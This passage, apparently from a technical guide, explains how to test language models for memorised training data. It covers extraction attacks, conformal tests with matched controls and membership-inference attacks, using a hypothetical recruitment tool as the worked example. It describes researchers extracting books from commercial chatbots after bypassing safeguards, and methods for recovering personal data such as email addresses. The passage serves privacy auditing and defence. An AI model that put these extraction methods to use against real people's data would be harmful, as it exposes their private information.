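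The two rows set different standards. A user would need about 3,000 queries for a 95% chance of extracting a passage that just reaches the 0.001 threshold, but only one query to extract a passage that passes the greedy test, if they can set the temperature to zero. For a tester with little money, allowing edits in the greedy test is the best value in the table because it raises the rate from 0.61% to 1.62% without any extra queries.

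Near-verbatim matching matters more for larger models. For *The Great Gatsby*, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had 76 passages that counted as extractable only when edits were allowed, while the 70-billion-parameter model had 1,606. The exact text had a probability of zero in 1,289 of those 1,606 passages.

Accepting near matches would be wrong for the addresses in the recruitment tool's training data, because one edit can change a house number. For these addresses, the tester should first standardise harmless differences, such as "St" and "Street", and then require an exact match.

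### When only text comes back

The standard test works poorly on commercial chatbots, which are trained to answer messages and tend not to continue a text that breaks off. Users also usually can't see token probabilities or run a beam search. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) designed a test that needs only the text of the replies and applied it to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 in August and September 2025.

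In the first phase, the researchers gave the model part of a book's opening, typically from its first sentence or two, and asked it to continue. They moved to the second phase if an unbroken run of words in the reply matched at least 60% of the part they had held back. They first had to bypass safeguards on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, but not on the other two models. In the second phase, they repeatedly asked for more text, without supplying any more of the book, until the model refused, the book ended or they reached a limit on queries.

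They then compared the combined replies with the real book, using a measure called near-verbatim recall:

1. A program finds runs of words that appear in the same order in both texts.
2. It joins runs separated by no more than two words and discards any result shorter than 20 words.
3. It joins what is left across gaps of up to ten words and discards any block with fewer than 100 matching words.
4. It adds up the matching words in the remaining blocks and divides by the length of the book.

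Runs of 70 and 45 words with a six-word gap between them would count as 115 words, because the total excludes the gap. Runs of 70 and 25 words would count as zero if no other run was near enough to join them.

The measure therefore misses some real copying, including passages that the model outputs in the wrong order. It also excludes imitation, so GPT-4.1's continuation of *A Game of Thrones* scored 0% even though it reused characters and events from the novel.

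For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the results of one run per model were:

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest block, in words | Requests to continue | Cost of second phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | 480 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | 52 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | 31 | $1.37 |

Ahmed and colleagues warn against reading such figures as a ranking, since they chose different settings for each model and mostly reported the run that extracted the most. The procedure stopped working on GPT-4.1 at the end of the first chapter, when the model refused to continue, but it may well have memorised later chapters. Even its 4.0% amounts to about 3,200 words.

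This book was also an extreme case. The researchers tested eleven books still in US copyright and two in the public domain, and most experiments recovered 10% or less of the book. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced over 94% of each of four books, two of them in copyright. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published on July 31, 2025, after the training cutoffs of all four models, and none of the models got past the first phase.

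They had mostly picked books that an earlier study found highly memorised by another model, Llama 3.1 70B, so their results are little guide to a typical book. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, in *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?*, tested 200 books on a range of models with downloadable weights and found that memorisation varied enormously between books and between models. They point out that an author can't learn how much of one particular book a model has memorised from an average over random training text. An applicant who asks about one particular CV has the same problem.

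The procedure still worked on some of the systems when the 90-day disclosure period ended in December 2025. Newer models have since replaced all four, so anyone who wants a figure for a current model has to run the test again.

### A looser measure and a disputed result

The minimum match length can greatly change how much text counts as extracted. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduced up to 85–90% of copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. The study gave the models a summary of each passage, generated 100 versions, and counted every word of the book that fell within a matching run of at least five words in any version.

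Cooper, who also worked on the study by Ahmed and colleagues, argues this procedure is invalid. Five-word matches are often coincidences, and a summary already contains names, events and phrases from the passage. The researchers removed five-word runs that also appeared in the prompt, but a model could still assemble a matching sentence from words scattered through the summary. They did not run the whole procedure on books too new to be in the training data, which would have shown how much coverage arises without memorisation.

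Some of their own figures support his objection. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, they reported coverage of 20–51% even though no single output matched more than 20 consecutive words of the passage it was meant to reproduce. In one comparison, GPT-4o fine-tuned on synthetic stories reached 19.4% for *The Handmaid's Tale*, and they described extraction in that condition as near zero.

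Cooper accepts that the longest matches, which exceed 460 words, are genuine extraction. He also considers it well established that fine-tuning can make a model output text from its earlier training. Although the 85–90% figure is unreliable, the risk is real and also applies to the recruitment tool. Fine-tuning on job applications could make the model more likely to output text from the supplier's training data, and a test that uses only the employer's applications would not detect this.

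### Personal data

Extracting personal data can take very little effort. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment with GPT-J-6B, an older open model trained on data that included Enron's emails. The researchers prompted it 5,000 times with an email header with every field empty. They checked every email address in the replies against the training data and found, on average over three runs, 374 different addresses that appear in the Enron emails.

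How often a detail occurs in the training data also matters. Hayes and colleagues used phone numbers as suffixes and found that those repeated more often were easier to extract. An applicant who applied to the employer every year may therefore be at greater risk than one who applied once.

Most of these tests give the model only the text before the missing part. This suits models that write from left to right, but diffusion language models start with blanks and fill them in over several steps, in any order, using the text on both sides. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* that diffusion models leaked much less personal data than left-to-right models when both received only the preceding text.

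Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, argue that this comparison understates the risk. They fine-tuned two diffusion models on 10,000 Enron emails, then supplied text from those emails with only the personal details blanked out. The models recovered these details at 2.5 to 4.5 times the rate they did when given only the preceding text. LLaDA-8B, one of the two, recovered 40.5% of email addresses, compared with 35.9% for an ordinary model of similar size that used greedy decoding and only the preceding text. The ordinary model still did better when the attack also used the text after the gap. All the models were trained on the emails five times to ensure there was enough memorization to measure, so these percentages are probably higher than they would be for a typical deployed model.

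The experiment matters to any employer that shares redacted CVs, because someone with a redacted copy and access to the model may be able to recover the removed details. Melis and colleagues include a test of this kind in PrivacyGuard. The test gives a model masked training data and checks whether the model can restore the personal details.

### Extracting addresses from the recruitment tool

Under the employer's plan, the tester checks whether a recruiter could get a past applicant's address by entering the opening of the application up to ten times. The tester can start with the bare model, where token probabilities are available.

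Suppose one applicant's address is 12 tokens long and comes directly after the opening, and the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.8. The probability of the whole address is 0.8¹², or 6.9%, and ten tries have a 51% chance of producing it at least once. At the same 0.8 per token, a 50-token passage would have a probability of only 0.0014%, below the 0.1% that Cooper and colleagues require. The model can therefore leak an address from an application that falls below that threshold. Short details are also easier to guess, so the matched control is especially important here.

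If pᵢ is the probability for applicant i, the expected number of applicants whose address comes out within ten tries is

Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)¹⁰]

With 20 applicants at 10% each and 3,980 at 0.001%, this comes to about 13 people, nearly all of them from the group of 20. The tester should report that group separately, since an average over all 4,000 would hide it.

The deployed tool returns only text, so the tester has to send it the queries, up to 40,000 for 4,000 applications. The tool may also respond to an unfinished application by assessing the candidate instead of completing it. The tester should therefore also try a version of the probe that asks the tool to complete the document, and count those results separately.

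## Telling memorised text from predictable text

Suppose the recruitment tool completes a past application with the applicant's real address in 6.9% of tries. The tool may have memorised the address, or it may have predicted it because the opening of the application named a village with only three streets. To tell which, the tester needs matched controls, in this case similar applications from outside the training data.

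Whether text is memorised or just predictable can matter in court. People involved in copyright disputes have asked Cooper about citing *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* as evidence. He disputes the study's coverage figures.

### The case for counting every reproduced text

One view is that a model has memorised a training text if it can reproduce it. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured memorisation this way in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* and found that it grew with model size, the number of copies of the text in the training data and prompt length.

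When a model reproduces a long text word for word, the best argument that it is drawing on its training data is that long texts are hard to guess. A model with a 50% chance of guessing each token would get 50 in a row right only about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. Models also reproduce a text more often when the training data contains more copies of it, which suggests the same explanation.

But some long texts are easy to continue. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports that a small open model, OLMo-2-1B, could complete many training texts word for word, especially software licences and other boilerplate. A model that has learned a template may be able to complete a new document that follows it.

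### The case against

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested what happens when the reproduced texts are missing from the training data:

1. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected the training passages that each could complete. The model received 25 tokens and had to produce the next 25 exactly.
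2. They deleted every exact copy of those passages from the training data.
3. They trained new models from scratch on the remaining data and repeated the completion test.

The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages. One of these came from a genealogy website that repeats the same questions for every surname. A much stricter filter deleted any stretch of text that shared at least five consecutive tokens with the passages. This removed about 31% of the training data, and models trained on the rest still completed about 1% of the passages, many of them simple patterns such as counting in Roman numerals.

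Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned models on garbled copies of recent texts. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to complete a social media post word for word from copies in which they had replaced about half the tokens at random.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, argue that producing a text does not prove that a model memorised it, since a model can add two numbers correctly without having seen that sum before. They trained small models on sets of 64-token passages, then gave each model the first half of a passage and asked it to produce the second. With very small training sets, the models completed every training passage. As the sets grew, the completion rate fell until it was almost identical to the rate on 10,000 passages outside the training data. Morris and colleagues conclude that, with enough data, the general predictability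 of the text explained all the successful completions of training passages.

### A comparison that answers both sides

In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) agree that reproducing a training text is not enough to show memorisation, but argue that it is good evidence when the model gives the text a higher probability than it gives comparable text from outside the training data. They also object that neither Liu and colleagues nor Morris and colleagues removed near-copies of training data from the texts they treated as unseen. A model that completes one of those texts may have memorised a near-copy of it from the training data.

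This objection fits the first study well, but Liu and colleagues make a narrower claim than it suggests. They searched the training data for near-copies of a few randomly chosen passages that had survived deletion, and found some for each passage. They conclude that overlapping runs of words are a poor way to define what the training data contained. An employer could run into the same problem after deleting an application at the applicant's request. Even after retraining, its tool could still produce the applicant's address if the same person also applied in another year.

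The objection is less convincing for the second study because Morris and colleagues took care to remove duplicates, though some near-copies may have remained. More importantly, they made the kind of comparison Cooper and colleagues recommend. When they extracted training and non-training passages equally often, the comparison gave no evidence of memorisation. Extraction can still be reliable evidence for models where the two rates differ.

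### The conformal test

Cooper and colleagues turn the comparison into a conformal test, which ranks a text's score among the scores of controls:

1. The tester chooses the candidates, which are the texts to test for memorisation.
2. The tester collects N controls from outside the training data. They should match the candidates in source, format, length and anything else that could affect the score.
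3. Before seeing any scores, the tester fixes the model, the sampling settings, the rule for choosing prompts, the scoring method and the acceptable false-positive rate, α.
4. The tester scores every candidate and control in the same way, for example by the probability of the exact suffix.
5. For each candidate, the tester calculates a p-value:

p = (1 + number of controls scoring at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1)

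6. If p is no greater than α, the tester concludes that the model has memorised the candidate. Otherwise, the tester makes no claim.

The same rule can be written as a threshold. Let K be α(N + 1), rounded down. The candidate passes if it scores strictly higher than the Kth-highest control.

This limits false positives because, if a candidate was not in the training data and the tester chose it in the same way as the controls, its score is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the ranking. It therefore has a K/(N + 1) chance of landing in the top K places, which is at most α. Tied scores count against the candidate, so they can only make false positives rarer.

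This argument relies on exchangeability: swapping such a candidate with any control would not change the joint probability distribution of the scores. The scores do not need to follow a bell curve or be independent, but the controls must be as predictable as the candidates would be without memorisation. If the recruitment tool's controls all came from overseas applicants with unusual addresses, their low scores would make the threshold too low, and the tester could mistake an easily guessed local address for a memorised one.

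### Testing the recruitment tool with 999 controls

Suppose the employer kept 999 applications out of fine-tuning, chosen at random from the same years as the rest. The tester gives the tool the opening of each one and records the probability it assigns to the correct address. At a false-positive rate of 1%, K is 0.01 × 1,000, or 10, so the threshold is the tenth-highest control score, say 2%.

One applicant's address has a probability of 6.9%, which is above the threshold. If three controls score at least as high, the p-value is 4/1,000, or 0.4%, and the tester can conclude that the tool has memorised the address. Another applicant's address has a probability of 1.5%, and 13 controls score at least as high. The p-value is 1.4%, so the tester makes no claim.

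With only 50 controls, the tester could not use a 1% false-positive rate. K would be 0.51, which rounds down to zero, and the smallest possible p-value would be 1/51, or about 2%, so even an address that the tool produced every time would fail. A 1% rate requires at least 99 controls. With 99, the threshold is the highest control score.

The 1% false-positive rate is an average over all the sets of controls the tester might have drawn. If the 999 controls are independent random draws, 95% of such sets will give a threshold with a true false-positive rate between about 0.5% and 1.7%.

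The tester also has to allow for the number of candidates. Suppose 100 of the 4,000 applications used for fine-tuning score above the threshold. Predictability alone would put about 40 there, which leaves about 60. Cooper and colleagues call this difference, as a share of all candidates, the calibrated memorisation rate:

calibrated rate = share of candidates above the threshold − K/(N + 1)

Here the rate is 2.5% − 1%, or 1.5%. The tester can report this rate but cannot tell which 60 applicants it represents. Bonferroni's correction would require 79,999 controls to keep the chance of even one false claim among 4,000 candidates below 5%. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more practical, but its guarantee holds here only if no scores are tied. The tester can avoid most ties by calculating probabilities over the full vocabulary instead of the top 40 tokens.

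### Prompts that supply the answer

A chatbot can reproduce almost any text if the user includes it in the prompt and asks the chatbot to repeat it. Cooper and colleagues asked an instruction-following version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat 3,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 3,000 newer ones. It repeated 70.1% of the training passages and 70.6% of the newer ones exactly. A tester who used only the training passages might have mistaken this repetition for memorisation.

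The conformal test needs no special rule to handle such prompts, because they raise the controls' scores as much as the candidates'. The threshold therefore rises too, and the tester makes no claim.

Controls can also expose less obvious versions of the problem. One method searches for an unusual prompt that makes a model produce a given text, and counts the text as memorised if the prompt is shorter than the text. Using a slightly modified version on Llama 2 13B, Cooper and colleagues found a 14-token prompt for a famous 17-token quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained. That prompt contained several words from the remark. The model may well have memorised Gretzky's line, but finding a shorter prompt does not prove it.

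### Short and long passages from Wikipedia

Cooper and colleagues then tested the base version of OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. The candidates were 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated from January 2021 to December 2023, when the training data ends. The controls were 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated 2024. The model received 50 tokens of each passage and had to produce the next 10 or 50 tokens exactly, using greedy decoding.

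| Length to complete | Training passages completed | False-positive floor | Floor as a share of completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 5% |

The floor comes from the p-value formula. A passage either succeeds or fails, so every success has the same p-value. At the shorter length, the model completed 91 controls, so the p-value is (1 + 91)/5,001, or 1.84%. At 50 tokens it completed only one. Testing only the training passages would have made the whole 7.54% look like memorisation, even though the model completes non-training passages about a quarter as often.

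The researchers also scored each passage by the model's probability of producing it exactly, and set the false-positive rate at 0.1%. This gave a threshold of 0.95 for 10-token texts and 0.0000089 for 50-token texts. The calibrated memorisation rate was 1.06% at 10 tokens and 2.64% at 50. The model produced the longer texts less often, but they gave more evidence of memorisation because it almost never produced controls of that length.

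No fixed threshold suits both 10-token and 50-token text. The threshold of 0.001 in Cooper and colleagues' beam-search study is more than 100 times stricter than this test required for 50 tokens, but far too lenient for 10. Addresses in the recruitment tool's data are closer to 10 tokens long, so the tester should set the threshold using control addresses of similar length.

Each model also needs its own threshold, because larger models are usually better at predicting text they have not memorised. With each threshold set to give a 1% false-positive rate, the calibrated rate for 50-token texts still rose with model size, from 7.62% for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model to 11.38% for the 32-billion-parameter model.

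### Contaminated controls

The only control that the model completed at 50 tokens was a poor one because it contained older text. A 2024 Wikipedia entry can reuse a paragraph written years earlier. After an exhaustive check, Cooper and colleagues found that 12 of the 5,000 controls contained older text.

Twelve contaminated controls can change the result a great deal when the highest few scores determine the threshold. At the strictest setting, where the threshold is the highest control score, removing these 12 raised the calibrated memorisation rate from 0.44% to 3.06%. Memorised controls make the test more cautious because they raise the threshold. Badly matched controls can make it less cautious, as in the example of overseas addresses.

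For the recruitment tool, a held-out application is contaminated if the employer fine-tuned the model on an application the same person made in another year. The tester should compare the names and addresses in the controls with the training data before calculating scores. Checking only the controls with high scores is quicker, but it can only lower the threshold, which makes memorisation easier to claim. A tester who does this should remove only confirmed copies and report the results with and without them.

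### When no close match exists

Some texts have no good control. Arthur Conan Doyle will never write another Sherlock Holmes story, so nobody can compare the existing ones with one too new to be in the training data. Cooper and colleagues suggest using looser controls, such as other detective stories or a wide range of English prose, and stating clearly what they were. This supports only the weaker claim that the model gives the text a higher probability than it gives other detective stories, which may be less predictable than a new story by Conan Doyle would have been.

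An employer that used every application for fine-tuning has a similar problem. The tester could use applications that arrived afterwards, but a new form or a different mix of jobs might make them easier or harder to predict.

Another option is to compare two models instead of two sets of texts. Morris and colleagues measure memorisation in bits, as the extra information that a model has about a text compared with a reference model that represents general patterns in the data:

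memorised bits = log₂ [ max(p_model, p_reference) / p_reference ]

The supplier's original model, before fine-tuning, could serve as the reference. If it gives an applicant's address a probability of 0.01% and the finished tool gives it 6.9%, the difference is about 9.4 bits. However, fine-tuning also teaches the tool where applicants usually live, so addresses it has not memorised may gain a few bits too, and measuring that gain requires applications held out from fine-tuning.

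### Testing a single book

An author usually wants to know about one book, not an average over many texts. Cooper and colleagues use a census, which scores every passage of the book instead of a sample. They tested Llama 3.1 70B on four books from its training data. The control for each was a book that the same author published after the training data ends. They gave the model 50 tokens at a time and scored each passage by the probability the model assigned to the book's next 50 tokens. The passages overlapped heavily and covered the whole book.

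The researchers first removed the control book's quotations from older works, which the model could have memorised from elsewhere. For example, *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's poem "The Raven". The researchers then set the threshold at the highest remaining score in the control book, rounded up to the next power of ten.

| Book in the training data | Control | Threshold | Share of book above threshold | Share at least 100,000 times above |
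|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | A single passage | Not reported |

These thresholds have no known false-positive rate. Neighbouring passages share most of their text, so their scores are not exchangeable. Each threshold also depends on the single highest-scoring passage in one control book, so a different control could have given a different threshold. This is less worrying because, as the last column shows, most of the text above each threshold was still above it after the researchers made it 100,000 times stricter.

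### Memorised text that nobody could extract

A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ queries to extract with 95% confidence. At a thousand queries per second, that is nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore define a text as extractably memorised only if it meets two conditions:

- Its score is above the threshold from the matched comparison.
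- A fixed procedure produces it within n queries with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

The tester chooses the query budget n and the acceptable chance of failure δ. For *The Da Vinci Code*, Cooper and colleagues chose 100,000 queries per passage and a 5% chance of failure. With those settings, 12.3% of the book was extractable word for word, and 18.7% with up to five edits per passage. The model had memorised 68.5% of the book, including the 12.3%, so more than half the book was memorised but unlikely to be revealed word for word by random sampling within that budget.

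Beam search, an alternative to sampling, recovered 10.4% of the book word for word, including 1.8% that sampling would not have reached within 100,000 queries.

Allowing a 5% chance of failure makes sense when claiming that a text will almost certainly come out, but it is a poor standard for privacy. With a budget of ten queries, an address would count as extractably memorised only if each query had about a 26% chance of producing it. The address with a probability of 6.9% would not count, even though a recruiter would have a 51% chance of seeing it within ten tries. The employer should set a much lower limit for personal data, such as a 1% chance of disclosure.

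### Why failing the test does not rule out memorisation

The conformal test limits false positives but not false negatives. A memorised candidate may fail because another prompt would have worked better, or because its score was high but a few controls scored higher. In some cases, Morris and colleagues could not extract any training passages but could still infer quite reliably which passages were in the training data (scoring 0.97, where 0.5 is random guessing).

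If none of the employer's 4,000 applications passes, the tester can report that this procedure found no evidence of memorisation at the chosen false-positive rate. The employer cannot use that result to tell applicants that the model holds none of their data.

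## Inferring training records from scores and embeddings

Even if the recruitment tool never outputs a past application, an outsider who can see the certificate classifier's scores and the language model's token probabilities may be able to tell that the employer used that application for fine-tuning. The outsider may then be able to work out who has applied for a job, or what the training data looked like. Separately, the document store keeps an embedding, or numerical version, of each document. Someone could turn these embeddings back into text.

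### Why training records tend to have lower loss

Loss measures how badly a model predicts the right answer. For a classifier it is usually −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.98 gives a loss of 0.02, and 0.6 gives 0.51. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the training records, so these tend to have a lower loss than similar records the model has never seen. The simplest form of membership inference flags a record as training data if its loss is below a fixed threshold.

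In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), Carlini, Chien and colleagues tried this on an image classifier trained on half of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. On equal numbers of members (images from the training data) and non-members, the threshold was right 60% of the time. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the attack should have been most reliable, only 48% were members, because a low loss often meant only that the picture was easy to classify. The 1% with the highest loss were all non-members, so the attack could confidently identify non-members but not members.

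### The likelihood-ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues therefore compare each record with itself instead of with other records. Their likelihood-ratio attack, known as LiRA, estimates how a model would score the record with and without having trained on it:

1. The tester trains many reference models, similar to the target, on random halves of a pool of data. Each record is in the training data of half the models.
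2. For each record, the tester takes the probability p that each reference model gives to the correct label and converts it to a score, s = log(p / (1 − p)). These scores roughly follow a bell curve.
3. The tester fits one bell curve to the scores from models trained on the record and another to the scores from the rest.
4. The tester gets the target model's score for the record and divides the height of the first curve at that point by the height of the second.
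5. If this ratio is above a chosen threshold, the tester flags the record as a member.

Suppose the recruitment tool's classifier gives the correct label for a scanned certificate a probability of 98.2%, which is a log-odds score of about 4. Reference models trained on that scan have an average score of 4, and those trained without it average 2. Both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A score of 4 is then e², or about 7.4, times as likely if the scan was in the training data, which is fairly good evidence of membership. If the models trained without the scan had also averaged 4, the same score would have been almost no evidence of membership.

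Training reference models for every new record takes a lot of computation. A less demanding version of the attack uses only models trained without the record, and calculates how unlikely they are to score it as high as the target model does. In tests by Carlini and colleagues, this version identified at most 20% fewer training records than the full attack at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

### What AUC shows and what it hides

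AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. AUC summarises performance over every possible threshold, including those that would misclassify half of all non-members as members.

The true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate is the share of members an attack catches when the threshold is strict enough to flag only, say, 0.1% of non-members. It measures how many people an attacker could identify with some confidence. Carlini and colleagues use two attacks to show why average accuracy is not enough. One identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses about everyone else, while the other has a 50.05% chance of being right about each user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first is dangerous.

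They found a similar conflict between real attacks on CIFAR-10 models:

| Attack | Right answers, half of records being members | Members caught at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| An older attack that makes confident guesses only about outliers | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| Likelihood-ratio attack | 63.8% | 8.4% |

A tester should report both AUC and the true-positive rate. Measuring the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate requires many non-members. With the 999 held-out applications from the recruitment tool, misclassifying just one as a training record gives a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

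### How many accusations are right

Suppose an applicant's current company has 10,000 staff and a CV for each of them. It wants to know who has applied for a job elsewhere, and 1% of them have. Its attack catches 5% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, so it correctly flags 5 of the 100 applicants and wrongly flags 99 of the other 9,900 people. Only 5 of the 104 accusations, or 4.8%, are right. With π as the share of people who are members, the general formula is

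share of accusations that are right = π × TPR / [π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR]

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. The same attack would be right 83% of the time if half the staff had applied, which is why tests with equal numbers of members and non-members can make an attack look more threatening than it is. If the company could keep catching 5% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, 34% of its accusations would be right.

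Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, measured the share of the likelihood-ratio attack's accusations that are correct. They set the threshold using only reference models, since a real attacker does not know which records the target was trained on. On a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with standard methods against overfitting, they aimed for a false-positive rate of 0.001%, but the actual rate averaged 0.033%. When 10% of records were in the training data, 91% of accusations were correct on average. When 1% were, the figure fell to 67% and varied widely between target models.

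Good training also weakened the attack. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, with thresholds set in the attacker's favour, it identified 10.3% of the training records on the original classifier, 2.7% after measures against overfitting, and 0.5% when training also started from a model pretrained on other images. Accuracy on new images rose from 93.6% to 97.0% over the same steps. Jebreel and colleagues suggest a warning sign that takes little computation, the ratio of average loss on new data to average loss on training data. This ratio was 71 for the original classifier and 1.4 for the last one.

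The records flagged at very strict thresholds also changed considerably between training runs, although rankings by likelihood ratio were more stable. The recruitment tool's tester should therefore not give the employer a list of "exposed" applicants based on one run.

### Thousands of reference models

Training reference models for attacks on language models takes a lot of compute, so most researchers have used weaker attacks that don't need them. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, wanted to know whether those attacks did badly because they were weak or because language models reveal little about which records they were trained on. They trained over 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on web text and ran the likelihood-ratio attack, typically with 128 reference models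 per target.

With ordinary training, in which a model sees each text once, the attack clearly beat guessing, but not by much. Its AUC ranged from 0.547 for the model with 489 million parameters to 0.699 for the one with 85 million, with no steady trend by size.

Training on the same data repeatedly made the models more vulnerable. Training a 44-million-parameter model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. For a 140-million-parameter model, ten passes raised it from 0.573 to 0.797. This matters to an employer that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand applications over several passes. Starting from the supplier's pretrained model may reduce the risk, as it did for the image classifiers, but only a test on the finished tool can show which effect is larger.

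The attack was a poor guide to what anyone could extract. Of the 1,000 texts it ranked as most likely to be in the training data, 713 were, compared with half of the texts in the whole pool. Even for the most extractable of those 713, someone would have needed about 230,000 queries to have a 90% chance of seeing it word for word. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between the risks of membership inference and extraction. The employer therefore needs to run both tests, since a tool could pass one and fail the other.

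Membership scores also do little to help an attacker choose between possible continuations of a text. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, generated 20 continuations for each prefix from known training passages and used various membership scores to pick the real one. Most scores did about as well as choosing the most probable continuation.

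### Attacks that never look at the model

Some earlier studies had reported much better results for attacks on language models. Many used texts from before a model's training cutoff as members and newer texts as non-members. In WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark of this kind, the members come from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and the non-members from pages dated 2023 or later. An attack could do well on this benchmark just by telling old text from new.

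*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) tested "blind" attacks, which guess whether a text is a member of the training data without querying the model. The best published attack on WikiMIA identified 43.2% of members at a 5% false-positive rate. Checking whether all the dates in a text were before 2023 identified 52.3%, and a simple classifier based on which words appeared in each text identified 94.7%.

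Blind attacks beat the published attacks on all eight benchmarks, including some whose creators had tried to remove differences between member and non-member texts. One benchmark compared research papers from February 2023 with papers from March 2023. Even there, the later papers were about 25 times more likely to contain certain terms, such as "GPT-4", which OpenAI released that March. These results show that the benchmarks could not separate membership from differences in the texts, but they do not prove that the published attacks detected no membership.

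The recruitment tool's tester can run the same check, which is especially useful if the non-members are applications that arrived after fine-tuning. The tester trains a word-based classifier on some of the members and non-members, then measures its AUC on the rest. If the AUC is clearly above 0.5, the tester needs better controls before drawing conclusions from the tool's scores.

### Cleaner comparisons

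*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes members and non-members from the same source. Developers usually shuffle the training data, and some publish the order along with copies of the model saved partway through training. For one of these copies, the data used before it was saved serves as members and the data used afterward as non-members. Shuffling keeps the two groups from differing systematically. The method works only for copies saved during the first pass through the data, because after that the model has trained on all of it.

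An earlier benchmark had instead removed non-members that resembled the training data, which treated members and non-members differently. Deduplication keeps only one of two near-copies in the training data, but two similar non-members can both remain because the benchmark's filter compared them only with the training data. A word-based classifier reached an AUC of up to 0.86 on parts of that benchmark, while blind attacks scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on CheckMIABench.

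Wang and colleagues then tested six published attacks on models from the Pythia family with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The AUCs ranged from 0.487 to 0.513, with standard errors of about 0.013, so none was significantly better than guessing. On OLMo 7B, the best of the five attacks they tried reached 0.521. They lacked the resources to run the likelihood-ratio attack, so these results are compatible with the modest success Hayes and colleagues had with it.

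Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMO-DETECT*, matched members with non-members. They collected non-members from the same sources as the training data of the OLMo 2 models, and rejected any text in which 20% or more of the 13-token sequences also appeared in that data. They then searched the training data for members with a similar mix of words, the same average length and, where available, similar dates. Blind attacks scored between 0.48 and 0.52 on the matched groups.

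Two of the 18 attacks on OLMo-Detect tied for the best average AUC, at 0.68. One of them, among the simplest tested, adjusts a text's loss for how well ordinary compression software can shrink it. That attack scored only 0.59 on data from the first and largest stage of training. Much of the difference came from purpose-built sets of maths problems, on which the eight more effective attacks averaged 0.86, compared with 0.59 on everything else. How often a text was repeated in training did not explain the gap. An average over a whole training set can therefore hide a much more exposed part, which could be an employer's applications.

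Shi and colleagues also made a version with members chosen at random instead of by matching. On web pages about maths, this raised one attack's AUC by 0.29 and lowered another's by 0.31. A bad comparison can therefore make a real leak look absent, or make a leak seem to exist where there is none.

### Model inversion

In model inversion, the attacker tries to recover features of the training data without already having a record to check. With an image classifier, the attacker can start with a random image and keep adjusting its pixels to raise the score for a chosen label. MITRE's *Invert AI Model*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, describes the general approach as exploiting the confidence scores a model returns.

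Fredrikson and colleagues introduced model inversion attacks on classifiers in the mid-2010s. According to Vassilev and colleagues, these attacks reconstruct class representatives, typical examples of what the model associates with a label. How much this reveals depends on the label. For the certificate classifier, a typical "forged" image would combine features of many forgeries and probably expose nobody. But if a classifier recognises staff at an office door, each label is one person, so a typical image could show that person's face.

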